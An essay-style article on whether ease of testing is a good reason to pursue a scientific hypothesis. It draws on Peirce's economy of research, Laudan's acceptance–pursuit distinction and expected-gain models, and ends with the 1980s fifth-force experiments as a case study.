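# Ease of testing as a reason for choosing which scientific hypotheses to pursue

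## Testing a hypothesis and believing it

Scientists can think of far more hypotheses than they can test, so they have to choose which to work on first. One test may take an afternoon with equipment already on the bench, while another needs a new instrument and decades of work. Companies and public institutes that test AI systems for dangerous abilities face a similar choice, because some dangers are much easier to measure than others. Philosophers of science use the term *pursuitworthiness* for how good the reasons are for putting effort into a hypothesis or an experiment. One possible reason is ease of testing, meaning how little money, time, skill and equipment an informative test needs. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how much it should count.

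The American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce described a simple case in the manuscript of his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903). A researcher must choose which of two hypotheses to test first. One could be tested satisfactorily in two or three days. The other might take a month to test but looks a good deal more likely to be true.

For Peirce, choosing which hypothesis to test first was a practical problem. *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901) observes that disproving a single hypothesis fairly often takes the whole working lives of several able people, and that there may be very many hypotheses about which we know next to nothing, in physics sometimes infinitely many. The order of testing therefore matters a great deal, because hypotheses left for later may never be tested.

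If testing a hypothesis and believing it require different standards, then choosing to test a hypothesis is not a way of backing it. This would undermine the argument that scientists should test the likelier hypothesis first because science aims at truth, since that argument treats the choice as backing.

### Acceptance and pursuit

In his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) explains that accepting a theory, in Laudan's sense, means choosing it over its rivals and treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working on it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) takes a fuller definition of pursuit from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, which includes refining a hypothesis, connecting it with others, applying it to new subjects, and deriving and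 testing predictions. Pursuit in this sense involves no stand on whether the hypothesis is true or even probable. A scientist can therefore alternate between working on two contradictory theories without being incoherent, but could not coherently accept both.

Laudan needed the distinction to address a puzzle about scientific progress, which he and Rachel Laudan later called the problem of innovation. A new theory has usually been tested less than its established rival, and its advocates have had less time to work out the details and fix its faults. If scientists ought to use only the best-supported theory, nobody should work on the new one. But then it can never gain enough support to justify its use, and science seems to advance only when some scientists ignore good reasoning.

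Hans Reichenbach and other logical positivists held that historians, sociologists and psychologists could describe how theories develop, but philosophers should ask only whether scientists are justified in the theories they choose. Fischer objects that scientific promise fits neither side of this division, because scientists use judgements of promise both to decide where to look before they have discovered anything and to justify what they pursue.

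Laudan's solution was to hold acceptance and pursuit to different standards. In *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), he argued that it was rational for the early followers of Copernicus to work on a sun-centred astronomy but unreasonable for them to accept it, because the evidence available in the sixteenth century favoured its rivals. He judged Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, as it stood in the 1930s, the same way, even though scientists now accept a rather similar theory. Critics complained that he wanted it both ways, and Laudan answered that he had designed the distinction to allow this. Fischer adds the medical case of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's proposal that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. It was worth pursuing well before it was worth accepting, since most research at the time of the proposal favoured the rival explanation, stomach acid.

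The outsiders in all of these examples turned out to be right or nearly right, which makes the distinction between pursuing a hypothesis and believing it look a little more convincing. But the distinction does not depend on their being right. If pursuing a hypothesis does not commit a scientist to believing it, the work can be reasonable even when it ends in a refutation. A theory can also be thoroughly acceptable and leave almost nothing to do. Fischer's example is David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, which solved a long-standing problem and thereby ended a research programme.

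The separate standard for pursuit is harder to specify. Laudan proposed the rate of progress, or how many new problems a line of research solves in a given time. His example was John Dalton's atomic theory. Most chemists of Dalton's day explained reactions by supposing that some elements bond more readily with certain others, an approach with a century of successes. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it predicted that substances combine in definite ratios, and chemists actively used this prediction to work out relative atomic weights.

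This cannot work as a general rule, because a brand-new theory has no record from which anyone could calculate a rate of progress. The rule therefore cannot explain why the first scientist took the theory up, which is what the problem of innovation asks us to explain. A theory that has progressed quickly may also slow down. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, also criticised the rule, with particular attention to whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. The Laudans themselves had already offered a different answer in *Dominance and the disunity of method* (1989). They argued that scientists in the same field do not share one set of standards, and that a community with divergent standards can encourage new theories and still reach agreement in the end.

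The distinction between acceptance and pursuit does not depend on Laudan's rule. The fact that a hypothesis is easy to test is no evidence that it will pass, so ease of testing cannot be a reason to accept it, but it might still be a reason to pursue it. The philosopher Will Fleisher, whose work Fischer discusses, uses the term "inquisitive reasons" for considerations that help an inquiry succeed without being evidence for anything. The testability of a theory is one of them.

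Some things that speed up research are not proper reasons to pursue a hypothesis. Fleisher imagines a scientist called Sammy, who works better when she eats sandwiches and has to choose between two laboratories studying equally viable theories, one of which is closer to a sandwich shop. Fleisher denies that this is a proper reason to prefer that laboratory's theory, partly because it is too weak to be worth considering. Fischer thinks that weightier practical matters can count, but that they bear on the whole research setting and don't change the merits of the theory itself. Ease of testing is hard to classify on this account because it depends partly on the content of the hypothesis, such as how sharp its predictions are, and partly on the equipment the laboratory happens to have. For example, if the department buys a better microscope, a hypothesis about cells may become the sensible one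 to test next without becoming more interesting.

### Testable in principle and easy to test

The word "testable" has a better-known use, which is easy to confuse with this one. The philosopher Karl Popper, whose *Logic of Scientific Discovery* appeared in German in 1934 and in English in 1959, wanted to tell science from pseudoscience. He wrote that the mark of a scientific theory was its "falsifiability, or refutability, or testability" (quoted in Velasco 2018, *Science and Testability*). Ballivian (2015) explains in *Putting Falsifiability in its Probabilistic Place* that a theory must prohibit something, so that some possible observation would contradict it. Popper's model was Einstein, who risked being wrong when he predicted that light bends around the sun. Popper thought Marxism and psychoanalysis compared badly.

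Popper demands that a theory be testable in principle, which means that a refuting observation must be possible, even if no government would ever pay for it. Ease of testing, by contrast, comes in degrees and changes with technology. For example, Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime. In the 1970s the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have found them, but other physicists failed to replicate his result. Physicists first detected the waves directly in 2015, using large interferometers, instruments that use light to register minute changes in distance. The prediction had always been refutable in principle, but better equipment made it easier to test.

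The Weber episode also shows why the definition of ease has to specify an *informative* test, since a measurement that people can make but cannot interpret is not an easy test, however little it costs. Physicists in the 1970s could build detectors and take readings, but they could not easily agree on what the readings meant, because Weber maintained that the groups who found nothing had performed the experiment incorrectly. In hindsight, his own measurements had not detected gravitational waves.

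Fischer places feasibility, or whether anyone can carry out the experiment at all, between Popper's notion and the question of cost. He treats feasibility as a precondition, so an impossible experiment is never a candidate for pursuit, but he admits that the line between infeasible experiments and those not worth their cost is blurred in practice. As costs rise, an experiment that was merely not worth doing can become infeasible, and better engineering can make it feasible again.

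### What a test costs

Peirce listed money, time, thought and energy as costs. He also counted the ideas that researchers might have had if they had used the same resources on something else, which economists call an opportunity cost. Even a successful test can therefore have been a poor choice.

How easy a hypothesis is to test depends partly on a laboratory's equipment and skill. An experiment may be easy for a group that already has the instrument, technicians and specimens, but out of reach for a group that has to start from nothing. Even a laboratory with ample funds and a full set of published instructions could find the test hard if it lacked the know-how. The sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to reproduce a type of gas laser, and reported in 1985 that scientists acquired the necessary know-how only by apprenticeship, through direct contact with other scientists.

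Testing a hypothesis can also put people at risk. The most direct way to find out whether a substance is poisonous to humans is to give it to people, but this could harm them, however little the test costs. Waiting can also hurt people. Fischer notes that when regulators withhold a verdict on a drug to gather more evidence, patients may get it later than they could have.

These burdens are hard to measure on a single scale, so calling a test "easy" can hide some of them. A test may need little money but carry a high risk, or be quick for one researcher but slow for the field. Scientists also often have a career incentive to publish more results and do less to check whether each one is reproducible. Fischer calls this rational as a career strategy but says it need not serve knowledge. A researcher who says that a hypothesis is easy to test may mean that it is easy for the field, or only for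 her.

### The streetlight effect

The story usually used to express suspicion of easy tests began as a joke. Garson O'Toole, who traces the origins of sayings, reprints two early versions in *Joke*, a posting to a linguists' mailing list. In the October 1932 issue of the American magazine *Boys' Life*, a Mr Snoop has lost a five-dollar bill in the next block but is looking for it here because the light is better. In *Esar's Joke Dictionary*, from 1945, a drunkard crawling under a lamp-post tells a policeman that he dropped his quarter about a block down the street but is searching under the lamp because there is more light. The story gave its name to the *streetlight effect*, which means searching where it is easy to look rather than where the answer is likely to be.

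The story is a less decisive argument against easy tests than it seems. The drunkard *knows* that the coin is a block away, so he has no chance of finding it under the lamp. Scientists seldom know where the answer lies. If he had dropped the coin somewhere along the street without noticing where, it would have been sensible to start under the lamp, because looking there takes a minute and, if the coin is not there, he has less street left to search.

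He could still go wrong after that. He might find nothing under the lamp and conclude that there is no coin on the street, letting his choice of where to look determine what he believes exists. Or he might keep searching the lit patch because the rest is dark, when he should be fetching a lantern. It would take evidence, rather than a parable, to show whether whole fields of science behave like this.

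### Three views of ease

On the most favourable view, ease of testing is by itself a good reason to pursue a hypothesis. Testing a hypothesis doesn't commit anyone to believing it, and an easy test leaves time and money for testing others. Rescher (1976), in *Peirce and the Economy of Research*, argued that Peirce's economic approach to research is useful for current problems in the philosophy of science.

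A more cautious view treats ease as only one factor among several. Duerr and Fischer argue that scientists should weigh what a project could teach them, and how likely it is to succeed, against the resources it requires. On this view, the easier of two equally instructive projects is the better choice, but ease does little to justify a project that could teach almost nothing.

One objection is that choosing hypotheses because they are easy to test distorts inquiry, and that scientists should instead choose important questions and then find ways to test the answers. Fischer cites an argument by King that gives this view some support. King argues that the demand for testable models in particle physics has drawn theorists away from simple, general theories and towards narrow, complicated ones.

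## Peirce's rule of trying the cheap test first

In his 1903 lecture, Peirce recommended starting with the hypothesis that was quicker to test, even though the other looked much more likely. By then he had been thinking for more than twenty years about how scientists should use limited time and money, beginning when he measured gravity for the United States Coast Survey, the government agency that charted the country's coasts.

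A pendulum swings faster where gravity is stronger, so physicists could work out the shape of the Earth by timing pendulums in many places. *Science and Philosophy*, a volume of Peirce's collected papers, includes his reasons for continuing this work. One was that pendulums measured how flattened the Earth is at least as well as surveys of long arcs of its surface, and cost far less.

In one episode from this period, Peirce acted much as his later rule would recommend. Two measurements of gravity at Berlin disagreed, and in 1875 General Baeyer suspected that swinging pendulums were rocking their own stands. Hirsch, who worked on timekeepers, called the fear unfounded unless someone observed the effect directly. Von Oppolzer, who had designed the stand, thought serious bending was improbable but offered no calculations. Peirce made a rough measurement at Geneva and found that the stand bent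 enough to explain the disagreement.

### The 1879 Note

Peirce published his "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" in a Coast Survey report in 1879. He asked how a researcher with a fixed amount of money, time and energy could make the most valuable addition to knowledge. He measured ignorance by the probable error, the margin within which half of all errors fall.

He began with what extra precision is worth. People who act on uncertain knowledge have to do more than is really necessary. For example, an engineer who doesn't know exactly how much weight a bridge will carry has to use extra steel. Better knowledge saves some of this wasted effort. If *r* is the probable error, Peirce took the value of each small reduction in it to be

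U = h · r / √(a + r²)

where *h* reflects how much the saved effort is worth and *a* is a constant. One way to read *a* is as uncertainty from other sources, which this particular research does nothing to remove. While *r* is large, each reduction is worth about the same. Once *r* is small compared with the other uncertainty, further reductions are worth less and less.

Peirce illustrated this in *The Evaluation of Exactitude* with a survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. The surveyor, Phoenix, measured one part of the distance extremely precisely and at great expense, but took the other part from a driver's guess. The precision was wasted because the total could be no more accurate than the guess.

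Each equal gain in precision also costs more than the one before. If every observation costs the same and their errors are independent, halving the probable error, *r*, takes four times as many observations, and quartering it takes sixteen times as many. Peirce defined precision as s = 1/r and took the cost of each small increase in precision to be V = k · s, where *k* is higher for more expensive kinds of research. He admitted that observations usually share some of their costs and errors, but supposed that these two effects would balance out in the long run.

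He then divided value by cost to get what he called the economic urgency of a study, or how much value the next bit of spending would buy:

urgency = (h/k) · r⁴ / √(a + r²)

Suppose a researcher has made 100 observations and has a probable error, *r*, of 1 unit. Another 300 observations would reduce the error to 0.5, and 1,200 more would reduce it to 0.25. The second step takes four times as many observations and removes half as much error. Even if every unit of error matters equally, each observation in the second step is only an eighth as useful as one in the first. If *r* is already small compared with the other uncertainty, each is only a sixteenth as useful.

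Peirce advised starting with the most urgent study and continuing until its urgency fell to that of the next one. The researcher should then work on both, at rates that keep their urgencies equal, and bring in further studies in the same way. By the end, the last dollar spent on each study should buy the same value, since otherwise she could do better by moving a dollar to the study where it buys more. Peirce gave the same advice without formulas in *Economy of Research*, where he added that on some subjects it may not be worth getting any information at all.

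Peirce used chemistry as his example of diminishing returns. In its early days, William Hyde Wollaston could make important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea-tray. By 1879, he thought, a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could not find anything of comparable interest.

In this model, cost affects the urgency of a study less than ignorance does. Doubling *k* halves the urgency, but doubling the probable error multiplies it by between eight and sixteen. Peirce therefore wrote that ignorance has between three and four times the economic importance of either the cost of the research or the value of the answer. A study can be urgent even when each observation is expensive, if scientists know very little about the subject. When Peirce compared two methods of measuring the same quantity, he again found that cost was "the smallest consideration".

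Peirce also applied the theory to his own work with a reversible pendulum, which can swing with its heavy end up or down. The measurement needs both positions, so he asked how to divide a fixed amount of time between them. He found that, without certain disturbances, the time in each position should be proportional to the distance between the point of support and the centre of mass. If those distances were 70 and 30 centimetres, the pendulum should spend 70% of the time in the position with the 70-centimetre distance.

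Peirce ends the Note by warning that his theory assumes the aim of research is to find the truth. When people do research for personal distinction, he wrote, "the economics of the problem are entirely different". He added that such researchers seemed to understand this well enough. A scientist who wants recognition may have good reason to keep refining a famous measurement long after the benefit to science no longer justifies the resources used.

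The Note appeared less than a decade after economists began to analyse choices by the value of one more unit of something. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks a case can be made that it was the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)*, the Note went almost unnoticed for about a century, until Rescher took it up in the 1970s. Rescher extended the idea of diminishing returns to science as a whole. He proposed that the number of important findings grows only as the square root of the number of routine ones. If 10,000 routine findings bring 100 important ones, 40,000 would bring 200.

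### From measurements to hypotheses

The Note is mainly about making measurements more precise. Peirce later applied the same thinking to what he called abduction, the step in which a scientist proposes a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. In a 1901 manuscript in *Science and Philosophy*, he wrote that a hypothesis should be testable and explain the facts, but that economy is just as necessary.

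Peirce thought that if a scientist can test a hypothesis at very little expense, that is a reason to test it early, even if there is hardly anything else to recommend it, since getting rid of it may clear the ground for others. His example was the decipherment of cuneiform, the ancient writing of Mesopotamia. Early on, scholars took up one or two hypotheses that nobody had considered likely and gained a great deal by quickly refuting them.

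Peirce listed other factors besides ease of testing, including whether there was reason to expect the hypothesis to be true. He thought that people have some instinct for guessing correctly, and that science could not have progressed without it. But he was much more suspicious of the feeling that a hypothesis is likely, because that often means only that it agrees with what the scientist already thinks. He believed that nothing had wasted so much time and money in research as attachment to such likelihoods, and he advised scientists to disregard a likelihood almost completely unless there were very solid grounds for it.

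He also wanted scientists to consider how testing one hypothesis would affect the rest of their research. A broad hypothesis can save them from repeating the same work on many subjects. A simple one may be useful even if it fails. For example, someone who suspects that two quantities follow a complicated equation might first try a straight line, because how the line misses the data may suggest what to try next. Peirce compared this to a billiards player thinking about where the balls will end up after the shot. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, he argued that simplicity also has a more direct economic advantage, because scientists can most easily work out what simple hypotheses predict and so can eliminate the false ones at less expense.

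In *On the Justification of Abduction* and the neighbouring parts of a 1902 grant application, Peirce says that scientists should prefer the hypothesis they could most easily prove false if it were false, other things being equal "or even considerably against equality". If they can dispose of a hypothesis very easily, they should adopt it at once and be finished with it. But while they hold it, they should do so in good faith and test it fairly.

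In his 1903 lecture, Peirce explained why low probability is not much of an objection to testing a hypothesis. Hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", and testing them takes a lot of resources. He thought economy was the only serious consideration in deciding what to test, because abduction "commits us to nothing". A hypothesis at this stage is only waiting to be tested, like a case on a court's list.

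Peirce allowed an exception. If a man claimed he could turn lead into gold, Peirce would tell him that he had no time to make gold. Here the improbability rests on strong evidence rather than just a feeling. Even so, Peirce insisted that improbability would count only indirectly, by affecting whether the test was a good use of time.

Scholars disagree about how much of abduction this covers. McKaughan (2008), in *From ugly duckling to Swan*, argues that abductive reasoning, as Peirce understood it, leads to judgements about which theories are more worth pursuing, and that these can be completely separate from judgements about truth. Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, objects that this leaves out the invention of hypotheses. If abduction were only ranking ideas by rules, anyone of normal intelligence could learn it, but Peirce thought that finding laws of nature took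 a Galileo or a Maxwell, and did not think even the physicist Albert Michelson had the talent for it. Mohammadian therefore divides abduction into two phases. Instinct first produces a few plausible hypotheses, and the scientist then ranks them by economic rules.

On either reading, the scientist still has to rank hypotheses by economy, but Mohammadian's makes the advice to start with cheap tests more sensible. Endless absurd hypotheses would be cheap to test. Peirce joked that a physicist with a strange result might suspect the positions of the planets, or a magic word spoken by the dowager empress of China. Nobody could test them all, however little time each took, so the rule is useful for a short list of hypotheses that already make some sense.

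### When the rule holds

A short calculation shows when to start with the hypothesis that is quicker to test. Suppose that at most one hypothesis is true, that every test is decisive, and that the researcher stops as soon as a hypothesis passes. Hypothesis A takes 3 days to test and has a 0.1 probability of being true. Hypothesis B takes 30 days and has a 0.6 probability. The probability that both are false is 0.3.

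If the researcher starts with A, she spends 3 days on it and has a 0.9 chance of needing another 30 days for B, for an average of 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 days. If she starts with B, the average is 30 + 0.4 × 3 = 31.2 days. She should therefore start with A, even though B is six times as likely.

In general, if *p* is the probability of a hypothesis and *c* is the cost of testing it, the two orders have these expected costs:

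A first: c(A) + (1 − p(A)) · c(B)

B first: c(B) + (1 − p(B)) · c(A)

The two orders differ only in the expected saving from an early success, which is p(A) · c(B) if A is tested first and p(B) · c(A) if B is. Starting with A has the lower expected cost when p(A) · c(B) is greater than p(B) · c(A), or equivalently, when p(A)/c(A) is greater than p(B)/c(B). With more than two hypotheses, the same comparison applies to any adjacent pair in the order, so the researcher minimizes her expected cost by testing hypotheses in descending order of probability divided by cost.

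In the example, testing A has about a 0.033 chance of success per day, and testing B has 0.02. B should go first if A's probability falls below 0.06. One of Peirce's hypotheses took two or three days to test and the other took a month, so the quick one could be roughly ten times less likely and still deserve to go first. The same formula explains the exception for the man who claims to make gold. If his claim had one chance in a million of being true and took 3 days to test, a day spent on B would be 60,000 times as likely to bring success as a day spent on his claim.

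The calculation also gives some support to Peirce's distrust of likelihoods. Suppose the researcher is wrong about A and it has no chance of being true. Starting with A then takes 33 days on average, which is 1.8 days longer than starting with B. If A's real probability is instead 0.3, starting with A takes 24 days on average, while starting with B still takes 31.2. In this example, she risks more by underrating A than by overrating it. This is true only because A's test is so much shorter than B's. If both tests took about a month, she would do better to start with whichever hypothesis was more likely.

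The order of testing saves no work if every hypothesis on the list is false. Mohammadian's main example is the work of the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who in 1964 and 1965 kept detecting an unexplained signal even when they pointed their antenna at dark sky. They could test whether New York City was the source by turning the antenna towards it. Testing whether the pigeons nesting in the antenna were responsible took more work, because they had to remove the birds and wash away their droppings. They could rule out a recent atomic test only by watching for a long time to see whether the signal faded. None of these was the source, and the signal turned out to be radiation from the Big Bang.

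Mohammadian thinks the best hypothesis to start with was that the antenna noise came from New York, because it was the easiest and cheapest to test. This is reasonable, since that hypothesis might have been correct and spared Penzias and Wilson the other tests. But all the ordinary explanations failed, so they would have had to do the same work in any order. Their success is therefore not much evidence for trying the cheapest test first.

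### When the rule fails

Many tests are not decisive. Suppose that, if A is true, the 3-day test would detect it only half the time. The test then has a 0.05 chance of succeeding, and starting with A takes 31.5 days on average, slightly longer than the 31.2 days for starting with B. For tests like this, the researcher should use the probability that the test will establish the hypothesis instead of the probability that the hypothesis is true.

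A weak test can also mislead people into thinking they have settled the question. After Peirce announced that the pendulum stand bent, Hirsch put a very sensitive level on the Swiss version of the stand and watched whether it moved while the pendulum swung. It stayed still, and he concluded that the stand was undoubtedly free of the problem. Peirce pointed out that a very sensitive level was a strange choice, because a less sensitive one would have had a natural rhythm closer to the pendulum's. Peirce later swung the same pendulum on the original stand and on another seven times as rigid, and found that the timing changed as his theory predicted. His test took more work than Hirsch's but was much more informative.

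The calculation also assumes, often wrongly, that only the total resources spent on the search matter. A doctor whose patient has chest pain might think a strained muscle is more likely than a heart attack, and might be able to check for a strain just by pressing on the chest. She would still check the heart urgently, because a delay could kill the patient. Someone testing for dangers may therefore want to test first for those that could do the most harm.

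The rule also treats each test as if it concerned only one hypothesis. If A and B were the only possibilities, a decisive test of either would settle both, so the researcher should choose the cheaper test regardless of the probabilities. With a longer list, it may be better to use a test that eliminates many hypotheses at once. If there are eight equally likely explanations, testing them one by one takes about 4.4 tests on average, while three tests are enough if each rules out half of those that remain. The three halving tests would still cost less on average even if each were 45% more expensive.

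Peirce explained this with the game of twenty questions, in which a player tries to identify an object by asking yes-or-no questions. If each question divides the possibilities in half, twenty questions can pick out one object from more than a million. He thought physicists could have studied light this way, asking first whether a ray is the same all along its length and then whether it is the same on all sides. He estimated that this would have brought them to the full theory half a century earlier.

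### Expected gain minus cost

The ratio of probability to cost works for a search that ends with a single true hypothesis. But scientists also choose between projects on different questions, where some answers are worth more than others and a refutation may be valuable. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, reconstructs Peirce's account to cover these choices by comparing what a scientist could expect to learn from pursuing a hypothesis with what the work would cost.

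In his simplest model, a scientist who starts with no view on a hypothesis can end up accepting it, rejecting it or still undecided. She gains if she accepts a truth or rejects a falsehood, and she loses if she makes either mistake. If she is still undecided, she has gained nothing. The expected epistemic gain, which is the value of what an inquiry might teach weighted by the probability of each outcome, is therefore:

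P(true) × [P(accept, if true) × value of accepting a truth − P(reject, if true) × loss from rejecting a truth]

\+ P(false) × [P(reject, if false) × value of rejecting a falsehood − P(accept, if false) × loss from accepting a falsehood]

Subtracting the cost of the work gives a measure of pursuitworthiness. Duerr and Fischer weigh projects in much the same way.

This model can explain Peirce's odd remark that the improbability of a hypothesis is sometimes a reason to try it. Suppose that accepting a truth earns 10 points, rejecting a falsehood earns 4, and either mistake loses 10. A test correctly rejects 80% of false hypotheses and wrongly accepts 5% of them. It correctly accepts only 10% of true hypotheses and wrongly rejects 5% of them. The expected gain from the test is 1.6 points if the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, but about 2.5 if the probability is only 0.1. The gain is larger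 for the less probable hypothesis because the test is much better at rejecting falsehoods than at accepting truths.

The example also shows that "easy to test" can mean several things. Nyrup points out that testability includes the chances of getting both reliable and misleading evidence. A cheap test that often gives the wrong answer can have a negative expected gain, so the scientist would do better to skip it even if it were free.

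### Objections to weighing gains against costs

Subtracting costs from gains is difficult because they have no common unit. Nobody knows how many dollars it is worth to learn that a hypothesis about the early universe is false. Nyrup considers two ways of avoiding this problem. One is to divide the expected gain by the cost, as the rule for ordering tests does. But this gives strange results for projects that are expected to do more harm than good. If a project has an expected gain of −4, raising its cost from 1 to 2 changes the ratio from −4 to −2, so the project looks better because it costs more.

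Nyrup prefers to treat cost as a limit. A scientist with a fixed budget looks for the set of projects with the highest expected gain that she can afford. Suppose that one project has a gain of 10 and costs 4, while several others each have a gain of 4 and cost 1. The large project has a higher gain minus cost than any of the small ones, 6 compared with 3. But with a budget of 4, she could do four small projects and gain 16 instead of 10, provided that she doesn't learn the same thing from them. This method doesn't require her to put a monetary value on knowledge. It doesn't rank individual hypotheses in a way that takes cost into account, but a scientist with a fixed budget can often manage without such a ranking.

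A researcher still has to compare one piece of knowledge with another. Peirce saw little use in defining "amount of knowledge" very exactly, since the laws of the economics of research are only general tendencies with frequent exceptions. But he thought it possible to say when one addition to knowledge is greater than another. This seems easy for two measurements of the same quantity, but it is much harder for a result in chemistry and a result in archaeology.

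Another objection is that scientists can't know in advance what they will find. Nyrup accepts that their estimates are often rough, and that the mathematics can make them look more precise than they are. He thinks the model is useful because it shows which considerations matter and how they trade off against each other. He does not claim that scientists do maximise expected gain, or that they would generally do better if they tried.

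Rough estimates are often enough when one test takes far more resources than another. To choose between a test that takes 3 days and one that takes 30, a researcher only has to judge whether the hypothesis with the quicker test is less than a tenth as likely as the other. But rough estimates are not much help in anticipating surprises. Peirce noted that small additions to knowledge are occasionally very valuable, and gave the example of Lord Rayleigh, who found a small discrepancy in the density of nitrogen that led to the discovery of argon. Under the 1879 model, measuring the density of a familiar gas more precisely would probably have seemed not worth the effort.

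If scientists accept only hypotheses that have passed tests, then choosing which ones to test by cost also affects which ones they accept. The risk of error is greatest when they stop at the first success. A false hypothesis might pass a cheap test by luck, and the true one might then never get its more expensive test.

One reply is that cost affects only the order of the tests, not their results. This reply works if the tests are decisive and scientists eventually get to the expensive ones. As a safeguard for cases where a single test is not enough, Peirce advised scientists to begin with the prediction that seemed least likely to come true, because one failure can refute a hypothesis but one success can't establish it unless it is trivial. A hypothesis that survives several such tests deserves some acceptance, however cheap the tests were.

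The reply is weaker for hypotheses that are never tested because there is always a cheaper one to try first. Peirce's advice on funding could worsen this problem, since he thought that research should continue where there were already trained people and working instruments, which favours questions that are easy to test with existing equipment. But he also wanted new money to go mainly to new fields, which could help, because he thought they would probably be more profitable and stay so for longer.

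## The fifth force, an unlikely idea that was easy to test

In January 1986 the physicist Ephraim Fischbach and four colleagues proposed a new fundamental force. The press called it the fifth force, because physicists already recognised four: gravity, electromagnetism and two that act inside atomic nuclei. It would be about a hundredth as strong as gravity and would fade over a few hundred metres. Many physicists doubted it from the start but tested it anyway, mostly with instruments small enough to fit in a room. They had largely settled the matter within four years, and almost none believe in the force now. If Peirce was right that unlikely hypotheses should be tested early when they are easy to test, this episode should show it.

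### A new reading of old data

Fischbach (2015), in *The fifth force*, traces the idea partly to some puzzling data on kaons, which are short-lived particles, and partly to a mine in Australia. The geophysicists Frank Stacey and Gary Tuck had measured the strength of gravity underground and found it 0.5 to 1.5% higher than the laboratory value. A weak repulsion with a short range could explain this, because it would slightly cancel gravity between objects in a laboratory but hardly affect masses further apart. Fischbach wrote the energy of two masses a distance *r* apart as

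V = −(G · m₁ · m₂ / r) · (1 + α · e^(−r/λ))

where α is the strength of the new force relative to gravity and λ is its range. Stacey's figures gave an α of about −0.007, with the minus sign meaning repulsion, and a λ of about 200 metres.

Fischbach then looked for experiments that already ruled this out. The two most precise ones had compared how different materials accelerate towards the Sun, so they could not have detected a force with a range of 200 metres. That left an older and less precise experiment by the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös and two colleagues, published in 1922. Before committing himself and a graduate student to a long reanalysis, Fischbach asked a German-speaking colleague to check the paper, and the colleague confirmed that Eötvös had compared accelerations towards the Earth.

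Eötvös used a torsion balance, a bar hanging from a thin fibre with a different material at each end. If gravity accelerated the materials differently, the bar would twist the fibre. He concluded that they accelerate equally to about one part in a billion. Franklin and Fischbach (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of the Fifth Force*, explain how his tables could have obscured an effect. Eötvös had compared water with copper and found a difference of −10 ± 2 billionths, five times its uncertainty. But he reported everything relative to platinum. Adding the copper–platinum result of 4 ± 2 turned this into −6 ± 3, which is only twice its uncertainty.

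Fischbach's group went back to the separate comparisons and plotted them against the number of protons and neutrons per unit of mass in each material. This number varies slightly between elements because the energy that binds a nucleus together changes its mass. The results fell along a straight line whose slope was eight times its uncertainty.

The effect was still minute. For platinum and magnalium, a light alloy, the line implies a difference in acceleration of about five billionths of the acceleration due to gravity. Two bodies that differed by this much would be half a micrometre apart after falling 100 metres.

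Even so, the effect was too large for the theory. If only the ground within a few hundred metres matters, a uniform Earth would exert an extra push of roughly 1.5 · α · λ/R, where *R* is the Earth's radius. With Stacey's figures, this is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ of gravity. The two metals differ by about 0.00094 in protons and neutrons per unit of mass, so their accelerations should differ by only 0.3 billionths of gravity. Fischbach's group had noticed that the two sets of data disagreed by a factor of 15, but called the agreement surprisingly good for such a simple model. Richard Feynman, a Nobel laureate, wrote to the *Los Angeles Times* that the paper contained "within itself its own disproof". The particle theorist Sheldon Glashow called the proposal a silk purse made out of three sows' ears.

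Fischbach replied that the Earth around Eötvös's laboratory was not uniform. A nearby hill or building could produce most of such a short-range force, so nobody could work out its strength, or even whether it attracted or repelled, without a map of the surroundings. This reply made the old data less informative and looks like an excuse, but experimenters could use it to choose better sites. Several physicists calculated that a balance beside a cliff could be 500 times as sensitive as one on level ground.

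### Beside cliffs, down a tunnel and up towers

Two groups submitted results in December 1986, less than a year after the proposal. Peter Thieberger of Brookhaven National Laboratory floated a hollow copper sphere in a tank of water near the edge of the Palisades, a cliff in New Jersey. If the cliff repelled copper more strongly than water, the sphere would drift away from it. Thieberger kept the water at 4°C, where its density hardly changes with temperature, to reduce currents, and lit the sphere for one second an hour so that a camera could record its position. Over five days it drifted away from the cliff at 4.7 millimetres an hour. To check for other causes, he heated one wall, tilted the tank and turned the apparatus through 90 degrees, but none of these explained the motion.

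The other group worked on a hillside at the University of Washington in Seattle, with copper and beryllium on a torsion balance that turned slowly inside its housing. A force from the hill would have twisted the fibre one way and then the other as the apparatus rotated. The group saw no such signal. The balance was so sensitive to tilt that the researchers had to tilt it deliberately, measure its response and correct their data. They also discarded readings taken when it leaned by more than 25 millionths of a radian.

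Neither experiment had an obvious fault, so physicists could not dismiss either one. Some theorists tried to reconcile the results by supposing that the force depended on a mixture of properties that happened to be nearly equal in copper and beryllium. The Washington group swapped the copper for aluminium, again found no sign of the force, and so excluded almost every such mixture.

Other tests followed quickly. Tim Niebauer and colleagues dropped copper and depleted uranium side by side, a modern version of the experiment Galileo is supposed to have done at Pisa, and found that they accelerated equally to within five parts in ten billion. This contradicted the fifth-force reading of Eötvös's data but was too imprecise to decide between Thieberger's result and the Seattle group's. Paul Boynton's group hung a ring, half aluminium and half beryllium, in a tunnel at the foot of a 130-metre granite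 cliff, and reported an effect about 3.5 times its uncertainty.

Physicists also tested whether gravity weakens with distance as Newton's law requires, by measuring it at different heights on a tower and comparing the readings with values calculated from gravity on the ground. The calculations depend on an accurate survey of the surrounding land. Donald Eckhardt's group at the Air Force Geophysics Laboratory took measurements on a television tower in North Carolina and at first reported a departure from Newton's law. The discrepancy disappeared when the group corrected for how it had sampled the terrain, and measurements on other towers showed no departure.

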